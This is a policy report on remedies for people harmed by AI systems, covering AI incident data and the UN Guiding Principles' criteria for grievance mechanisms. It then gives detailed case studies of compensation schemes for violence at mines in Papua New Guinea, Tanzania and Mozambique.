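# Redress for people harmed by AI systems: what worked in mining, garment factories and social media, and what AI companies should build

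## What redress is and how to tell whether it was delivered

Redress is the process by which a person who has been harmed complains, gets a hearing and has the harm put right. When artificial intelligence causes the harm, the process seldom reaches that last step. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined what followed 1,060 incidents involving AI, including a car crash, wrong advice from an airline's chatbot and fake nude images. It found some acknowledgement of the harm in 54% of incidents and some form of remedy in 15%. The people harmed received compensation in 65 incidents, or 6%.

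Those categories do not quite match what a victim would mean by the words. "Acknowledgement" includes denials and justifications as well as apologies, so Tesla's release of vehicle logs to suggest driver error counts towards the 54%. "Remedy" combines compensation with criminal charges, dismissals and fines, which normally go to the state. Xiao and colleagues count takedowns and product recalls under "reform", although a takedown may be what matters most to someone when a fake nude photograph of them is circulating. They found removals or recalls in 121 incidents and compensation in 65. Allowing for an unknown overlap, between 11% and 18% of incidents led to compensation, a removal or a recall.

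The incidents were submitted before December 2024 to the AIAAIC repository, a public collection that volunteers compile mainly from news reports. The researchers listed ten kinds of response found in 200 incidents with tangible outcomes, then had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, search the summary and linked articles of every incident for each kind. Three people coded a sample of 200 to check the results. The model agreed with them 87% of the time on whether a response had occurred, but only 80% on compensation. Because the outcome is so rare, a few false positives per hundred incidents would make up much of the 6%, so it is safer to read that figure as "a small minority" than as a measurement.

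Publicity also determines which incidents anyone can study. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route into a public database as a series of filters. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and report it. The report must then reach the database and fall within its scope. Sudden, dramatic harm to an English speaker with resources tends to get through. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may not, because no single borrower can afford to pursue it and no journalist reports it.

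AIAAIC has this tilt too. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9% of AIAAIC's incidents came from the United States, 6.5% from the United Kingdom and 5.9% from China. Slow harms are also missing. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analysed 1,331 incidents involving children from AIAAIC and two other repositories, gives growing dependence on a chatbot as an example. Other databases share the problem. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) attributes the AI Incident Database's tilt to its reliance on press reports, almost all of them in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, notes the same skew towards large, English-speaking AI companies.

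For serious harms, this bias probably makes the record look better than it is. Press attention is one of the few things that push a company to respond, so harms that nobody reported are less likely to have led to a remedy. The record also misses some remedies, because Xiao and colleagues could not see private responses and few of the lawsuits in their set had ended when they looked. Including confidential settlements and routine refunds would raise the figure by an unknown amount.

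### What a remedy can consist of

Remedy is what the person receives, and money is only one form of it. OHCHR (2024), the UN human rights office, gives five forms in its guide to access to remedy:

- Restitution returns the person to the earlier situation, as when a bank reopens an account that a fraud-detection model wrongly froze.
- Compensation pays for harm that has an economic value, such as wages lost after a faulty screening tool rejected an applicant.
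- Rehabilitation means care: counselling for a teenager whose classmates circulated AI-made sexual images of her, for instance.
- Satisfaction covers a halt to continuing harm, an apology that accepts responsibility, or a public correction for someone whom a chatbot falsely called a criminal.
- Guarantees of non-repetition are changes to a model, a policy or a law that stop the same harm from happening again.

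Many cases need several of these together. Under the international standards that OHCHR summarises, redress should be adequate (in proportion to the harm), prompt, and effective (it ends the abuse and brings the person as close as possible to the position they would have been in without it).

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) offers a coarser scheme made for AI. Recourse halts the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention acts before it occurs. Prevention needs scrutiny when a company describes its response to a complaint, because a redesigned chatbot may protect later users but does nothing for the user already harmed. Xiao and colleagues make the same point about reform in general, and OHCHR makes it about fines, which may show the public that a company has been held to account but give the victim nothing.

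In this report, a grievance mechanism is any organised procedure outside the courts for receiving and resolving complaints of harm. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) also include courts in their definition, but the narrower sense is more useful for comparing company schemes. A complaint need not allege a breach of law. The Guiding Principles define a grievance as a perceived injustice, which may be based on a contract, a promise, custom or a general notion of fairness. They use the term "operational-level grievance mechanism" for a procedure that a company sets up, alone or with others, for people affected by its own operations.

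A person harmed by an AI system may bring a claim against the developer, which trains the model and makes it available, or the deployer, which uses the model in a service or a decision that affects people. A deployer might be a hospital, a lender, an airline with a chatbot or a public body. One firm can be both developer and deployer. How the two should divide responsibility is a hard question, and a claimant often cannot tell from outside which of them made the mistake.

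### The UN Guiding Principles and their eight criteria

The Guiding Principles are the nearest thing to a common standard for company redress. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in June 2011. They create no new obligations in international law, but governments and companies have since built them into laws, codes and contracts. They have three pillars:

- States have a duty to protect people from abuse by companies. A government might require lenders to tell applicants when a model scores them.
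- Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and to remedy harm that they cause or contribute to. An employer would test a hiring model for discrimination before using it, and put things right for applicants it wrongly excluded.
- People who suffer abuse must have access to an effective remedy. A patient whom a diagnostic system misjudged would have somewhere to take the complaint, and a real prospect of a result.

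Under the second pillar, the Principles do not require a company to provide a remedy itself if it neither caused nor contributed to a harm and is linked to it only through a business relationship, though it may play a part in the remedy. This limit matters in AI because models pass through many companies.

Principle 31 sets eight criteria for effective mechanisms outside the courts. The first seven apply to all of them, and the eighth applies only to operational-level ones.

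| Criterion | What it asks for | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Users trust the mechanism, and someone answers for its fairness | People outside the product team rule on complaints about a chatbot |
| Accessible | Those who need it know of it and can use it | A woman with no account can report a fake image of herself in her own language |
| Predictable | Clear steps, time frames and possible outcomes | The complaint page gives a deadline for each step and lists the remedies on offer |
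| Equitable | Claimants have fair access to information and advice | A refused borrower gets the main factors behind the score and free help in reading them |
| Transparent | Claimants hear about progress, and the public can judge performance | The company publishes outcomes, including refusals and the grounds for them |
| Rights-compatible | Outcomes accord with international human rights | A settlement over a biased hiring tool also ends the bias |
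| A source of learning | Patterns in complaints lead to changes | Repeated reports of one dangerous medical answer lead engineers to fix it |
| Based on dialogue | Users help to design it, and the parties seek agreed solutions | The company consults victims of image abuse before it designs the reporting form |

The last criterion is based on the objection that a company cannot legitimately be the only one to decide a complaint against itself. If talks fail and someone has to rule, the UN text calls for an independent third party.

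OHCHR describes the criteria as a minimum for mechanisms to build on, and warns operators against picking only the easy ones. The criteria mostly concern procedure. Only rights-compatibility deals directly with what claimants get, and OHCHR deliberately leaves its content open because whether a remedy works depends on the circumstances and on the judgement of the person harmed. That choice is defensible for a global standard, but it means a company can publish deadlines, translate its forms, consult its users and still pay or correct almost nothing. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), for example, cites the consulting firm Accenture's grievance procedure for AI-related concerns as a good practice, but gives no figures on what complainants received.

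### The remedy gap

All of this matters more because courts are not open to everyone. The Guiding Principles put courts at the core of access to remedy and treat company mechanisms as an addition. But many people with a right to remedy have no usable forum, either at home or in the company's own country. This is called the remedy gap, and researchers have studied it closely around mines in Tanzania and Mozambique.

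For people who sue in their own country, cost is often the first obstacle. They may need a lawyer, expert witnesses, travel and translation, and where the loser pays both sides' costs, a failed claim can ruin them financially. These costs can easily exceed the amount at stake. In one case collected by Xiao and colleagues, a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 for reputational harm from its autocomplete suggestions. Claims can also be slow. OHCHR finds that human rights cases against companies can take several years, and complex ones decades. Judges may be corrupt, or may face pressure from officials and businesses. People also fear retaliation, which can mean dismissal, an abusive lawsuit or violence, and can extend to relatives and witnesses. For survivors of sexual violence, giving evidence can itself cause psychological harm.

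A claimant who sues in the company's home country must first persuade a foreign court that it has jurisdiction. The law may treat the parent company and its local subsidiary as separate, so that the firm with the money is not liable. The company also holds the relevant documents in another country. Some legal systems cap the remedy at what courts where the harm occurred would have granted, which removes much of the reason for suing abroad. A report to the UN Human Rights Council on access to courts quotes a description of domestic remedies for corporate abuse as "patchy, unpredictable, often ineffective and fragile", and adds that these problems are worse in cross-border cases.

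AI widens the gap in two ways. First, people who don't know that a model was used in a decision have no reason to complain about the model. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights therefore holds that remedy depends on telling people about an AI system both before and after it is put to use. Second, people who do know may still not know where to complain. *Access to remedy and the technology sector* (2021), a paper from the UN human rights office's B-Tech project, links this difficulty to the network of business relationships behind a product, which obscures who should provide the remedy.

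A company mechanism can handle claims across borders faster and more cheaply than a court. But it may be the only forum for people in the remedy gap, and the company knows that. A claimant who cannot credibly threaten to sue has little bargaining power, so a mechanism's actual results need the closest inspection in places with a remedy gap.

### Counting people from harm to remedy

Companies tend to report how many complaints they received and resolved. OHCHR warns that these totals alone may raise doubts about a company's commitment, and suggests publishing rejections and the reasons for them, outcomes, follow-up, average duration and claimants' satisfaction. A stricter test is to count how many people were harmed, how many of them complained, were eligible, got a decision and won, and how many then received the payment or correction, since only that last group has been given a remedy.

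Suppose a company runs an AI tool that makes false statements about 10,000 people. The numbers are invented.

| Stage | People | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 10,000 | |
| Complained | 1,000 | 10% |
| Eligible | 300 | 30% |
| Decided | 250 | 83% |
| Upheld | 80 | 32% |
| Paid or put right | 50 | 63% |

Of the 1,000 complaints, the company finds 700 ineligible, rejects 170 and upholds 80. It closes each of these 950 files when it makes its decision, even if a claimant who won has received nothing, so it can truthfully report that it has closed 95% of complaints. But only 50 claimants, or 5%, have received anything, and 30 who won are still waiting. Those 50 are 0.5% of everyone harmed, which is also the product of the five percentages in the table.

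The stages show where people drop out, and the fix depends on the stage. If few of the people harmed complain, they may not know about the mechanism or may be afraid to use it. If many complaints are rejected as ineligible, that suggests the rules are narrow. If many people win their claims but don't receive the remedy, that suggests the company doesn't carry out its decisions.

A low rate does not prove that a mechanism is unfair. Perhaps most of the 700 ineligible complaints were spam or concerned another company's product. An outsider can tell only if the company publishes its reasons for rejecting complaints and lets someone independent check a sample of files. The first row is harder to fill in, because possibly nobody knows how many people an AI system harmed. In that case, it is better to give an estimate and explain its basis than to start the count at complaints. Starting there makes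 a mechanism that nobody can find look as good as one that is widely used.

Few mechanisms publish all six numbers, and the incident data are even less detailed. Xiao and colleagues' coding can record that compensation occurred, but it counts the case of the single entrepreneur in Milan and DoorDash's $2.5 million class settlement over misleading tipping practices as one incident each.

For the people who reach the last row, it also matters how long they waited between the complaint and the day the money or correction arrived, and whether the remedy was adequate, judged against the loss and against what they had asked for. A deletion after two days and a deletion after two years both count as "put right", though after two years everyone the victim knows may have seen the image.

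The third is what they gave up in return. Some companies pay only if the claimant signs a legal waiver, a promise not to sue. Two claimants who received the same payment are in different positions if only one signed a waiver. The Guiding Principles state that operational-level mechanisms should not be used to block access to courts, though a company that pays a claim understandably wants to know that the matter is over. Someone with no usable court may feel that they lose nothing by signing, but the waiver could matter later if a court abroad agrees to hear cases like theirs.

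## Porgera, Papua New Guinea: a mining company compensates survivors of sexual violence

Security guards at the Porgera gold mine, in the highlands of Papua New Guinea, raped women who lived nearby. From 2012 the mine's majority owner, the Canadian company Barrick Gold, offered women whose claims succeeded a package worth about 23,600 kina ($9,200) if they waived their right to sue. In all, 119 women accepted. Eleven others found American lawyers, refused the package and reportedly received about 200,000 kina each.

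The fullest account is Knuckey and Giannini's *Righting Wrongs?* (2015). They led research by the human rights clinics of Columbia and Harvard law schools, which had investigated abuses at the mine since 2006.

### The assaults and the lack of anywhere to go

The mine opened in 1989, and Barrick took it over in 2006. Mining left residents less land to farm, while the local population grew from about 9,000 in 1990 to perhaps 50,000 in 2010. Many people searched the mine's waste dumps for gold so they could buy food. Guards on patrol, sometimes in groups of five or more, caught women there, beat them and raped them. Some survivors still had damaged sight or hearing years later. Husbands who learned of a rape sometimes beat their wives, divorced them or demanded the return of the bride price.

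Many women feared that reporting an assault to the police would lead to retaliation or prosecution for trespassing. Those who did report one told the clinics that officers took no action. Suing was also unrealistic. "I don't have money to take a gold mine to court," one woman said. The courts were weak, the mine was remote and many of the women could not read.

Barrick spent years rejecting the allegations. In 2008 the mine's general manager told a landowners' group that its claim of gang rapes was "most distasteful" and untrue. The company changed course in 2010, when it sent a team of 15 to the mine to interview more than 650 employees and called the results "disturbing". Fourteen people implicated in the investigation lost their jobs and police made four arrests, but as of late 2015 the clinics knew of no convictions. Barrick announced a compensation scheme in October 2011 and opened it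 a year later.

### How a claim went through

Barrick wrote the scheme's rules and funded it. It set up a non-profit association, whose members included Barrick representatives, to oversee the scheme, and hired Cardno, an Australian development contractor, to run it. The scheme was officially called *Olgeta Meri Igat Raits*, "All Women Have Rights".

A woman could claim if a current or former mine employee had sexually assaulted her. The rules at first covered assaults from 1990 to 2010, including those before Barrick took over the mine. The rules excluded people whom guards had beaten or shot, and the families of people killed at the mine.

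Experts on violence against women had warned Barrick that publicity could endanger claimants, so Cardno spread the news by word of mouth. The only office was in a public place. It took new claims in eight sessions of one or two weeks, about twelve weeks in total, before the nominal deadline of 25 May 2013.

At the office, an officer helped the woman write a statement and then assessed it. If the police or a former national ombudsman hired by Barrick had already investigated the assault, the officer presumed the claim was genuine. Otherwise the officer considered whether the account was consistent, how the woman had first reported the assault and whether anything else supported it. The officer applied a lower standard of proof than a criminal or civil court would, which suited crimes that many of the women had never reported.

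The officer's assessment went to an independent expert, John Numapo, a former chief magistrate of Papua New Guinea, who decided the claim. Women could appeal, and the final appeal went to a panel of senior Papua New Guineans. Of 31 appeals, 19 succeeded, so many of the early refusals were probably wrong. Knuckey and Giannini, who criticise much else about the process, accept that staff judged individual claims independently of Barrick.

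Early claimants understood that their remedy would be a choice of goods such as chickens or second-hand clothes, supposedly to start a small business, and many found this insulting. Later agreements promised a "business grant" of 15,000 kina, which staff simply paid into the woman's bank account. Most packages also included three years of school fees for her children, medical costs, counselling and a short business course. Women without children generally got about 5,000 kina more in cash instead of the school fees.

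Barrick said the average package was worth 23,630 kina and the lowest 23,040, although the clinics saw signed agreements for as little as 20,180 and could not explain the difference. Barrick based the amounts on local case law, after its lawyers found that courts in Papua New Guinea awarded at most 20,000 to 25,000 kina for rape. The company described this as a minimum, and almost everyone received about that much. Barrick had promised individual packages, but women with very different injuries received nearly the same sum, and there was no published formula like the one used after the Rana Plaza factory collapse.

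Before signing, a woman could talk for free to an "Independent Legal Advisor", a local lawyer. Barrick's association paid this lawyer, who had a desk in the same room as the staff taking claims, and several claimants thought she worked for Cardno. She explained the waiver and offered to go with women to the police, but she did not advise them on whether they could realistically sue abroad. EarthRights International, the American organisation that represented the eleven women, said she did not press for better remedies either. A fund could help pay for an outside lawyer, but no claimant used it.

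In the last step, the woman waived her right to bring any civil claim connected with the assault, in any country, against Barrick, the mine or the association. In return, she got the package and a statement of "regret" that explicitly did not admit liability. After criticism, Barrick added a sentence to the waiver in 2013 clarifying that criminal cases could still go ahead.

### How many women received what

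Barrick gave the clinics these figures in June 2015.

| Stage | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Women assaulted | Unknown | |
| Claims lodged | 253 | |
| Eligible | 137 | 54% of claims lodged |
| Settled with a package | 119 | 87% of eligible claims |
| Settled separately, with EarthRights' lawyers | 11 | 8% of eligible claims |

The other seven eligible claims lapsed, in some cases because the claimant had died. Just over half of all claims therefore ended in some kind of settlement. Barrick had not published its reasons for the claims it rejected.

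The eleven women settled in April 2015. The terms are confidential, but people in Porgera reported that each woman received 200,000 kina. When the news spread, the women who had already signed went to the scheme's office and asked for another 180,000 kina each. In June Barrick gave them 30,000 each, which raised their average to 53,630 kina, about a quarter of what the eleven reportedly received. Barrick told the clinics that the extra money was meant to make the two groups' payments roughly equal. EarthRights denied that it had done so, but Barrick's explanation confirms that the eleven had been paid more. One of the other women said, "Our case is the same. Barrick must treat us equally."

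### Two evaluations, and what they agree on

Knuckey and Giannini's team conducted more than 130 interviews between 2011 and 2015. They spoke to women who had accepted packages, refused them or never applied, and to guards, police and officials. They checked these accounts against documents such as signed agreements. They also interviewed women Cardno had recommended, and asked about positive experiences when interviewees didn't mention any. The sample was not random, so the interviews cannot show what share of claimants held a given view. The clinics were also not neutral observers, because they had campaigned over the assaults, commented on a draft of the scheme and referred women to it.

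Barrick commissioned and paid for the other evaluation, by the consulting firm Enodo Rights. Its author, Yousuf Aftab, describes the method in *Pillar III on the Ground* (2016): 26 indicators drawn from the UN Guiding Principles and international law, an external committee, and interviews with Barrick, Cardno, experts, and successful and unsuccessful claimants. A human rights lawyer from the highlands interviewed the survivors, according to Enodo Rights' *Letter to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre*. The report includes answers from 62 women who took part in the scheme.

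Despite their different sponsors, the two teams agree on most of what went wrong. Staff did not always follow the written procedures, and many women did not understand the process. Secrecy also failed, since the men of Porgera knew about the scheme anyway, while Enodo found 13 women in one community who believed they had valid claims but had heard of it too late. Because the scheme dealt only with sexual violence, anyone seen at the office was likely to be taken for a rape survivor. If it had also covered beatings, women could have gone there without revealing that they had survived sexual violence.

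The gravest finding is that many of the 119 women counted in the table as receiving a remedy did not get to keep it. A number of women told the clinics that relatives had threatened or beaten them and taken some or all of the money. Aftab reports the same of the "vast majority" of those interviewed, and concludes that successful claimants were often worse off, financially and socially, than before they applied.

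### Were the payments generous?

Many of the clinics' interviewees thought the compensation was far too low for what they had suffered, but Enodo Rights' *Executive Summary* (2016) calls the remedies "equitable, even generous, under international law".

Enodo's judgement relies on a comparison with a 2010 award by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which gave $60,000 in non-economic damages to a woman raped by Mexican soldiers. Enodo scaled this award by average income, which was about $16,200 in Mexico and $2,650 in Papua New Guinea, and got about $9,800.

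EarthRights International objected that Enodo had wrongly called this an adjustment for purchasing power. Such an adjustment compares what the same goods cost in each country. Prices were higher in Papua New Guinea than in Mexico, so EarthRights put the equivalent award at about $80,000. At the December 2014 exchange rate, the women's final average of 53,630 kina was worth roughly $21,000, about twice Enodo's benchmark but a quarter of EarthRights'.

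EarthRights has the stronger argument. Scaling by income makes sense for lost wages, but this award was for pain and trauma, which are no less severe when the victim earns less. EarthRights points out that under Enodo's method, a company would pay about one-sixteenth as much for the same rape in Papua New Guinea as in Canada. Barrick Gold has nevertheless responded to criticism of the payments by saying that Enodo's review found them "appropriate, equitable and generous".

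The two sides also disagree about who was to blame. Enodo Rights praises Barrick's design and faults its implementation, but also partly blames international organisations. It accuses MiningWatch Canada, one of these organisations, of exposing claimants to abuse by publicising the scheme. EarthRights responds that a visit it made with MiningWatch and the clinics led about 30 more women to claim, and that Enodo itself had found secrecy useless. *Barrick consultant delivers biased report on inequitable remedy mechanism for rape victims* (Coumans 2016) makes MiningWatch's own case, alleging bias and factual errors in Enodo's review.

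EarthRights accepts that companies probably have to fund such reviews. It objects that Barrick alone chose the reviewer, even though the UN human rights office had recommended someone whom claimants also found credible. A consultant who depends on companies for work has a reason to please them, so Enodo's praise for the payments is less persuasive, and its finding that most of the women interviewed had lost their money is more persuasive.

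Many people remained outside the scheme. In October 2015 a local group, the Akali Tange Association, said it was helping another 280 people complain to Barrick about deaths, injuries and assaults, including alleged rapes. Barrick and its subsidiary later paid the consultancy BSR to study how people harmed at the mine could get a remedy. BSR kept editorial control over the resulting report, *In Search of Justice* (2018), which still recommended ways to improve access. In it, BSR thanked residents for sharing "stories of frustrated attempts to achieve remedy for harms".

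### Design by the company or with survivors

Before opening the scheme, Barrick consulted women's rights advocates in Papua New Guinea, police, doctors, Human Rights Watch and John Ruggie, author of the UN Guiding Principles. As far as the clinics could find out, it did not consult any survivors. It also largely kept out the two local groups that had done most to expose the assaults, arguing that "patriarchal groups" might discourage women from coming forward. The local women's association it consulted received company funding and, by Barrick's account, had never raised an allegation of sexual violence by mine staff.

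When the clinics interviewed survivors in 2011, they found them eager to discuss remedies, and several said they would attend a meeting with the company. Designing a scheme without survivors is quicker, and a meeting could have exposed them to the violence everyone feared. But even one meeting would probably have shown Barrick that women objected to chickens as compensation for rape.

Whether to pay cash is the harder question. The experts had advised against it because male relatives would take the money. Claimants wanted cash, EarthRights and others supported them, and the scheme paid it. Male relatives then took the money, as the experts had predicted. Aftab concludes that Barrick should have trusted its original consultations. EarthRights replies that a paternalistic mechanism cannot combat a patriarchal society, and that the choice belonged to the women, even if some chose badly.

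Both positions treat the form of payment as a choice between cash and no cash. Knuckey and Giannini suggest deciding with each woman how to manage her risk, for example through staggered or delayed payments, goods she had asked for, or help to move away. Their suggestion seems the best argument for joint design, because survivors knew which relatives were dangerous and the experts knew what had gone wrong elsewhere. It is uncertain whether this would have worked, because nobody tried it at Porgera and a violent husband could take a delayed payment too.

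The clinics want companies to do more than consult survivors, and either design the mechanism with them or let both sides appoint an independent body to design it. This would also have addressed a lack of trust, because women who had heard Barrick deny the rapes for years had little reason to believe in a process the company had designed alone.

### Is it fair to ask for a waiver?

Companies have asked for waivers elsewhere, including at the North Mara mine in Tanzania. Porgera is unusually informative because two groups of women with similar claims against the same company settled on very different terms.

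The argument for waivers is that a company is more willing to pay if the payment settles the claim. Without a waiver, a woman could have accepted compensation from Barrick and then sued it in a Canadian court. A company that expects this may offer less, or nothing. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Barrick had retained, added that a waiver allowed the company to apologise formally. However, the agreements that the clinics saw contained no apology.

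The argument against is that people with no alternative will sell a strong claim for very little. To use invented numbers, suppose a foreign court would award 600,000 kina and a woman with a good lawyer has a one in three chance of winning. Her claim is worth about 200,000 kina before costs. Without a lawyer, her chance is close to zero, and an offer of 23,000 kina looks better than nothing. The women described the same reasoning. One who had signed said, "I didn't know there could be people to fight for me."

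Eleven of the 130 women who settled found a lawyer. If each of the eleven cost Barrick 200,000 kina, the average waiver was worth about 17,000 kina to the company, close to the 15,000 it first paid in cash. Barrick could argue that this price was reasonable because it had no way of knowing which women would find lawyers. But so few did partly because the scheme provided only an adviser who did not fight for them. If every woman had been properly represented, the waivers would have cost far more.

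The comparison is limited because the 200,000 kina figure is hearsay, and the eleven may have had stronger evidence or just more publicity. They also settled their claims and presumably gave up the right to sue, so the most likely explanation for the gap is bargaining power. The waiver harmed the survivors who received less by preventing them from suing for more later.

Barrick paid the extra 30,000 kina even to women who had already signed settlement agreements and, on paper, could no longer sue. Protest and an embarrassing comparison were enough to make it pay. This weakens the claim that companies pay only when claimants give up the right to sue, although Barrick might never have opened the scheme without that condition.

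In a 2013 opinion on Porgera, the UN human rights office said that companies should avoid waivers as far as possible, but that international standards do not prohibit them. Knuckey and Giannini want a strong presumption against waivers and suggest instead that companies deduct what they have already paid from any later court award. If a woman has received 50,000 kina and a court later awards her 200,000, the company pays the remaining 150,000. This prevents double payment, which was one of Barrick's stated concerns, but leaves the company open to a lawsuit.

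An offset is the better default for serious harm. A waiver is defensible if the claimant has had her own lawyer, independent of the scheme, who can tell her what the claim might be worth in a foreign court and negotiate on that basis. Urgent care should never depend on whether she signs. Barrick conceded this in 2013, when it opened medical treatment to all eligible claimants, but several women later said they could get treatment only after signing.

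## Tanzania and Mozambique: grievance panels at mines accused of violence

Three African mines differ in who rules on complaints of violence by guards and police. At North Mara, a Tanzanian gold mine that belonged to Barrick's group, the company judged complaints against itself and rejected 109 of the 117 that alleged excessive force. At Montepuez in Mozambique and Williamson in Tanzania, settlements of London lawsuits led to panels outside the mining companies. By May 2025, four years after the Williamson settlement, that mine's panel had upheld 41% of the cases it had decided, but the mechanism had paid only 214 people.

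### North Mara: the company decides

Barrick took over North Mara in 2006 and for years ran it through a subsidiary, Acacia Mining. As at Porgera, residents who had lost land searched the mine's waste rock for gold, and the mine relied on local police to drive them out. RAID, a British human rights organisation, and MiningWatch Canada documented shootings, beatings and sexual assaults. Reports link guards and police to at least 77 deaths after 2006. Acacia acknowledged that 32 "trespassers" died at the mine between 2014 and 2016.

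The company set up its first grievance mechanism around 2012, when the London law firm Leigh Day was representing some of the victims. Several victims said the company urged them to leave the lawsuit and sign a legal waiver in return for a package, which fell short of what they had been promised. Some packages consisted of "sponsored employment", so the victim had to work for the remedy. When the company later made new awards to some of these people, it deducted the wages they had earned.

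After Acacia settled the lawsuit in 2015, villagers who complained found the company unresponsive. According to RAID, Acacia cleared its backlog in late 2016 by rejecting more than 90% of complaints as unsubstantiated or inconclusive. Acacia's 2017 annual report puts the figure at 109 of 117, or 93%. Some of the claims may have been weak, since old injuries are hard to prove. But the company held most of the evidence, and its loss of interest after the settlement suggests that it had been responding mainly to the lawsuit.

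Acacia revised the mechanism in 2017 and 2018. The new written procedure provided vouchers for legal aid and had two stages, a "facilitated dialogue" and then a hearing before a three-member committee. However, the mine appointed all three committee members, directly or indirectly, and its investigators presented its case at the hearings. Complainants told MiningWatch that the "dialogue" was a single home visit, in which an employee asked about their finances. None had a lawyer, and some had never heard of the vouchers or didn't know they could ask for a hearing.

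The company reported remedy plans for 19 of the 47 complaints it processed under the new rules. That is a much higher share than before, but the complaints involved land and pollution as well as violence, and a plan does not show that the remedy was delivered. In 2019 Barrick bought out Acacia's other shareholders. The mechanism effectively closed, and Barrick did not replace it.

### Montepuez: a lawsuit creates a panel

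The British company Gemfields began mining rubies at Montepuez, in northern Mozambique, in 2012. Residents and informal miners accused guards and police of killings, rape, beatings and forced evictions. Gemfields rejected the allegations and blamed most of the violence on rival gangs. In 2019 it settled a London lawsuit that the law firm Leigh Day had brought for 273 people. Gemfields agreed to compensate them, pay for farming projects and set up an independent grievance mechanism for victims Leigh Day had not represented.

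The settlement also barred Leigh Day from bringing further claims over earlier events. Gemfields had reason to want this because it was paying to end the litigation. But people who had missed the lawsuit lost access to the lawyers who knew the evidence best, and the grievance mechanism meant for them did not open until February 2021.

A local consultancy ran the new mechanism. Fact-finders investigated each complaint, and a five-member panel drawn from civil society, universities and the community ruled on it. The standard of proof was the balance of probabilities, meaning the complainant's account had to be more likely true than not.

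Gemfields hired another consultancy, Synergy, as independent monitor. Synergy has carried out at least three reviews:

- The first covered June to November 2021. People whose complaints had been resolved were generally satisfied, but there were "severe delays" at every step, and elderly women and resettled families had trouble using the mechanism.
- The second, which ran to June 2022, found "limited progress" in showing claimants that they could get a remedy.
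- The third covered March to August 2024, after Gemfields had relaunched the mechanism. Procedures had improved, but remedies for serious abuses had not improved to the same degree.

An independent panel was therefore not enough to get people a remedy quickly. The monitor at Williamson publishes a count for each stage, so readers can see where the delays occurred.

### Williamson: from 5,830 grievances to 214 payments

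Petra Diamonds, a company listed in London, owned most of the Williamson diamond mine. According to the *Human rights* page on Petra's website, Leigh Day notified the company in May 2020 of claims by 32 people over injuries and deaths linked to the mine's security operations. The number of claimants later rose to 72. Petra settled in May 2021 without admitting liability.

In the settlement, Petra agreed to create an Independent Grievance Mechanism (IGM) for severe abuses connected with the mine's security since February 2009. It opened in November 2022. The *Fourth Independent Monitor Report* (2025) describes how the IGM works.

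The accounting firm PwC, which Petra appointed, runs the secretariat, and the secretariat appointed the other bodies. After staff register a complaint and check that it falls within scope, an eight-member fact-finding team investigates. A panel of Tanzanian experts then decides whether the evidence is strong enough and what the remedy should be. A panel member reads the decision to the complainant at a meeting called a "remedy dialogue", with a free lawyer present. The complainant and Petra each have 21 days to ask a separate Review Panel to reconsider. Once the complainant signs a settlement agreement, a fund manager pays the money. Petra also appointed the two monitors, Frank Femi Omere and Harold Sungusia, who visit the site and publish their findings.

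These were the cumulative figures in May 2025.

| Stage | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Grievances lodged | 5,830 | |
| Complainants registered | 3,530 | 61% |
| Within scope | 2,845 | 81% |
| Investigated | 2,278 | 80% |
| Decided | 1,760 | 77% |
| Accepted | 716 | 41% |
| Agreement signed | 391 | 55% |
| Paid | 214 | 55% |

The 214 people paid were 6% of registered complainants and 3.7% of the grievances lodged. Those shares make the mechanism look worse than it was, because many cases were unfinished. Of the 3,532 cases that reached the scope check (two more than the number of registered complainants), 48% had failed, 32% were undecided, 14% had succeeded but were unpaid, and 6% had been paid. If the undecided cases succeed at the same rate as earlier ones, roughly 1,170 people would eventually win, equal to a third of registered complainants and a fifth of grievances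 lodged.

The IGM lost the most complainants before anyone looked at the evidence, because staff could not reach 2,043 of them. Many people had first complained to the mine, before the IGM existed, and staff had to find them again and invite them back. Many of them probably lost their claims because of the long gap between complaint and registration.

The panel then rejected 1,044 cases for lack of evidence. In some of these cases, the evidence was poor because of how the IGM had collected it. The Review Panel told the monitors that medical assessments were often very brief. In one case, a man said guards had beaten him, and a doctor hired by the IGM reported that he had no hearing loss, without naming any test that could have shown this. But some claims were false. Staff described a growing number of attempted bribes, and one man, after being paid, came back to mock them for believing him.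 The rejection rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the standard of evidence was too high.

After a case succeeded, the main delay was in telling the complainant. The panel had not yet communicated 568 of its decisions. If the decisions already communicated had the same success rate as the rest, about 485 people knew they had won, and 391 of them, or four in five, had signed. By May 2025 a panel member based at the site was communicating about ten decisions a day, a pace that would clear the 568 in under three months. Another 177 people had signed and were waiting for their money.

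### What the successful complainants received

Awards for rape started at 40 million Tanzanian shillings, about $15,000 at the time. Awards for severe beatings and shootings were supposed to start at 20 million. But in a sample of 15 cases, the monitors found four men who had received only 3 to 5 million because someone had classed their cases as ordinary "beatings". One had been shot. Another told the monitors that guards had beaten him unconscious and that he had woken up in a morgue. He received 5 million shillings, about $1,900, and was still having treatment years later.

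The IGM had already decided to review his case, and the monitors recommended checking all similar ones. If four in 15 is typical, hundreds of successful complainants could eventually be affected, but the sample is too small to tell. Awards had risen after the monitors' earlier criticism that they were low, so the published reports seem to have helped.

Money was also the only remedy many people got. All 15 complainants the monitors interviewed said an apology mattered to them, but none had been offered the chance to discuss one. Some awards included medical treatment, but the insurance scheme meant to cover it was not yet running, so people spent their compensation on doctors.

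Free lawyers were available, which was an improvement on North Mara, but they were not very effective. They normally received a decision on the morning the client would hear it. In the three meetings the monitors watched, the lawyer asked the client in front of the panel member whether he accepted the offer, without first advising him in private. One successful complainant recalled being told there was "nothing to refuse", and said people had been scared.

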